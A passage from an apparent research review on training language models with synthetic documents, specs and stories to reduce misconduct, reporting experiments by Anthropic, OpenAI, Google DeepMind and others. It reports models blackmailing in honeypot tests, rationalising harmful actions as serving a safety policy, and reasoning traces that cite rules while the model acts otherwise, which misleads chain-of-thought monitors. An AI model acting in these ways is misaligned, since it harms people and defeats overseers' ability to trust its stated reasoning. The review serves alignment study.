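The 41 million tokens of documents also have to be written and trained on. Suppose training on the documents and then on 2,000 conversations works as well as training on 80,000 conversations alone. The documents then replace 78,000 conversations, and they reduce the total number of tokens only if those conversations average more than about 525 tokens each. That is more likely for conversations with long traces than for short exchanges.

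With enough data, training Qwen3 only on conversations with traces caught up with the other method. Both brought misconduct close to zero, so the test could no longer distinguish them. These results come from a single training run at each size. They suggest documents are most useful when good examples are scarce, but it would take a harder test to show whether they still help when examples are plentiful.

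### Reasons or more rules?

Developers can try to make a spec cover new situations by explaining its rules or by adding more. A model that knows why a rule exists may be able to work out what to do in a case the rule doesn't mention. But detailed rules leave less to interpretation, and general values may be too vague to rule out a harmful action.

Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values and motives behind them, and the third divided them into many subrules. The second and third were about the same length, and the researchers used the same amount of training data for each of the three. The second and third specs both led to lower misconduct rates than the rules alone.

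Reasons had a clearer advantage over subrules when the researchers examined how the models justified harm. Some models trained on the bare rules reinterpreted a safety policy as an excuse for a harmful action. The table shows how often this happened.

| Model | Bare rules | Rules with subrules | Rules with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

This is some of the most direct evidence that reasons add more than extra detail does, because the subrules controlled for length. But the researchers found these excuses by reading the models' stated reasoning, so the fall in overall misconduct matters too. The fine-tuning conversations in this comparison also contained reasoning traces, so the models could have learned the reasons from the traces as well as from the documents.

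### Constitution documents and stories

Anthropic has used documents on a larger scale. To create varied texts about Claude's constitution, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divide them into several thousand subtypes. Claude then drafted documents of each subtype, and a separate copy of Claude revised them. Some of the documents were neutral about the constitution or critical of it. Open-ended discussions of the constitution, similar to a student's report on a country's constitution, worked best, as did texts that resembled pretraining data.

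The researchers also generated stories about AIs that follow the constitution, to counter the science fiction they suspected Claude was imitating. A story can give a character's reasons as well as its actions. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary chat training, significantly reduced misconduct on the honeypots, although the stories weren't about blackmail or the other test scenarios. Adding about 12,000 stories to the constitution documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI handling difficult conversations calmly, setting boundaries or managing self-criticism. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether those skills mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

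Training on a large set of constitution documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The baseline model had the same kind of chat training but no documents, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the constitution from that of extra training on well-written text. Lowet and Kurzeja included such a control on a small model, using documents about careful work, and found that ethical content mattered. Their constitution data contained no harmful requests, yet training on it also made the model about 15 points better at resisting attempts to elicit harmful answers over several turns. But the data mixed stories with advice, so the stories may not have caused all of the improvement.

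Improving conduct by training on documents takes a lot of data. One of Anthropic's mixtures contained over 300 million tokens and lowered the blackmail rate from above 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the data approached 350 million tokens. The advice dataset was about a hundred times smaller and almost eliminated misconduct on the honeypots. However, Anthropic used the advice to train Claude Sonnet 4, which had already been through safety training, and the documents to train a base model that afterwards received only general chat training.

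### Knowing the principles and following them

Kutasov and colleagues also rewrote each document as a user's question and an assistant's answer containing the same information, then trained separate models on the two formats. The models trained on documents recalled facts about the constitution better and made up fewer. On open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour, they did only slightly better.

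A model may pick up most of its knowledge from documents in pretraining and learn how to use it from chats. Training an assistant to answer questions about unfamiliar facts might therefore teach it those facts, or teach it to invent answers on the subject.

Models that recalled more of the constitution gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less often. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had absorbed some of the principles and not just memorised the text. But the models had trained on different amounts of material, and training on more documents could have improved recall and behaviour independently. Models also answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this was true even of Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

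Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar difficulty with Gemini 3 Flash. Training on documents was much better than training on chat examples at teaching the model to name the intended traits, but early versions didn't reliably show those traits in conversation. In the final results, chat fine-tuning improved performance on all four alignment tests, while document fine-tuning improved it on most of them and often added to the gains from chats.

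The team also struggled for weeks with documents that severely reduced the model's abilities. The team thinks that starting from a pretrained model, instead of one that had already learned to chat, lessened these losses. Chat examples caused problems too. A set that taught the model to ask for clarification of vague requests led it to do so even when asked "What is 1+1?".

### Later training

The effect of Anthropic's constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues started with four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the documents, and used reinforcement learning to reward harmless behaviour in each. The three versions trained on the documents stayed ahead of the fourth on the constitution and alignment tests. This shows that the effect can survive further training with the same aim, but later training often has other aims.

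OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a less favourable test. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs choose the aligned action. They trained a second copy on scenarios with misaligned choices, and gave a third copy neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on subjects such as maths and coding, with no safety training.

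The two kinds of scenario still produced different scores on multiple-choice questions close to the training material. On most chat tests the difference disappeared, although the model trained on aligned scenarios behaved better in a blackmail test. When the models acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

This contradicts the results with specs less directly than it might seem to, because the scenarios described AIs in general instead of explaining a spec for the model itself, and no later examples showed the model how to apply the principles. Li and colleagues had also found documents much less effective without such examples. Model size and training settings may also matter. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to limit the harm that a 120-billion-parameter model learned from bad advice, but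 couldn't do so reliably with models of 30 or 550 billion parameters.

### When a few examples point the other way

Baines and colleagues tested how easily later examples can override the documents. They invented a trading port where an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to jobs. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter of rules for sharing out the work, and others on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches led to the same choice of crew.

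When the two approaches called for different crews, GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters) followed the charter 90% of the time if trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if trained on the others. This agrees with the cheese experiment. The researchers then replaced 2% of the assignments (164) with ones that favoured the opposite approach. With this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the other model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

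The charter model described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

The same weakness appeared in the email test. Qwen2.5's misconduct rate after documents and fine-tuning was 6%. It rose to 31% when 2% of the fine-tuning examples went against the spec, and to 67%, its level before any of this training, when 20% did. With 2% bad examples but no documents, the rate was 65%, so the documents gave some protection, but the fine-tuning data still needs careful checking.

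Documents also did little for rules that the examples never covered. In another version of the port experiment, the assignments all followed the charter but never required two of its seven clauses. The charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with those clauses from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone apply them. A model may therefore need worked cases somewhere in its training, though not necessarily in the fine-tuning targets.

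The port is a weaker test of reasons than Li and colleagues' specs. Its documents present following the charter as the clerk's purpose, but explain much less about why each rule is worth following. If the charter had included a convincing reason for each clause, the trained behaviour might have generalised better or lasted longer against the conflicting examples.

### The model's own reasoning

Teaching reasons through documents may also help keep a model's reasoning traces useful for monitoring. Developers can have a monitor, usually another model, read these traces for signs of planned misconduct. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that training directly on the content of traces may make them less faithful to how the model reaches its decisions.

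Training on documents can teach a model principles without prescribing what it writes in its reasoning trace. Kutasov and colleagues list this as an advantage of documents. Li and colleagues suggest that training on documents and then on examples without traces might help keep traces useful to monitors, which is plausible but needs testing. The models with the lowest misconduct rates in the email test were trained on traces, so a developer who left traces out might have to accept somewhat worse conduct. Korbak and colleagues think supervising the reasoning can be reasonable if it greatly improves alignment and makes monitoring only slightly less effective.

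Leaving reasoning traces out of the training targets doesn't guarantee that the traces stay unchanged, because the same weights produce the trace and the reply. Training on documents can also change the traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a case in which documents with no examples of hidden reasoning made a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

Baines and colleagues saw a different problem when they trained a Gemma model on the charter documents and then used reinforcement learning on assignments that fit both approaches. In its traces, the model often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases found only in the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. A monitor that took the quotations as a sign of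 the model's intentions would have predicted the wrong choice.
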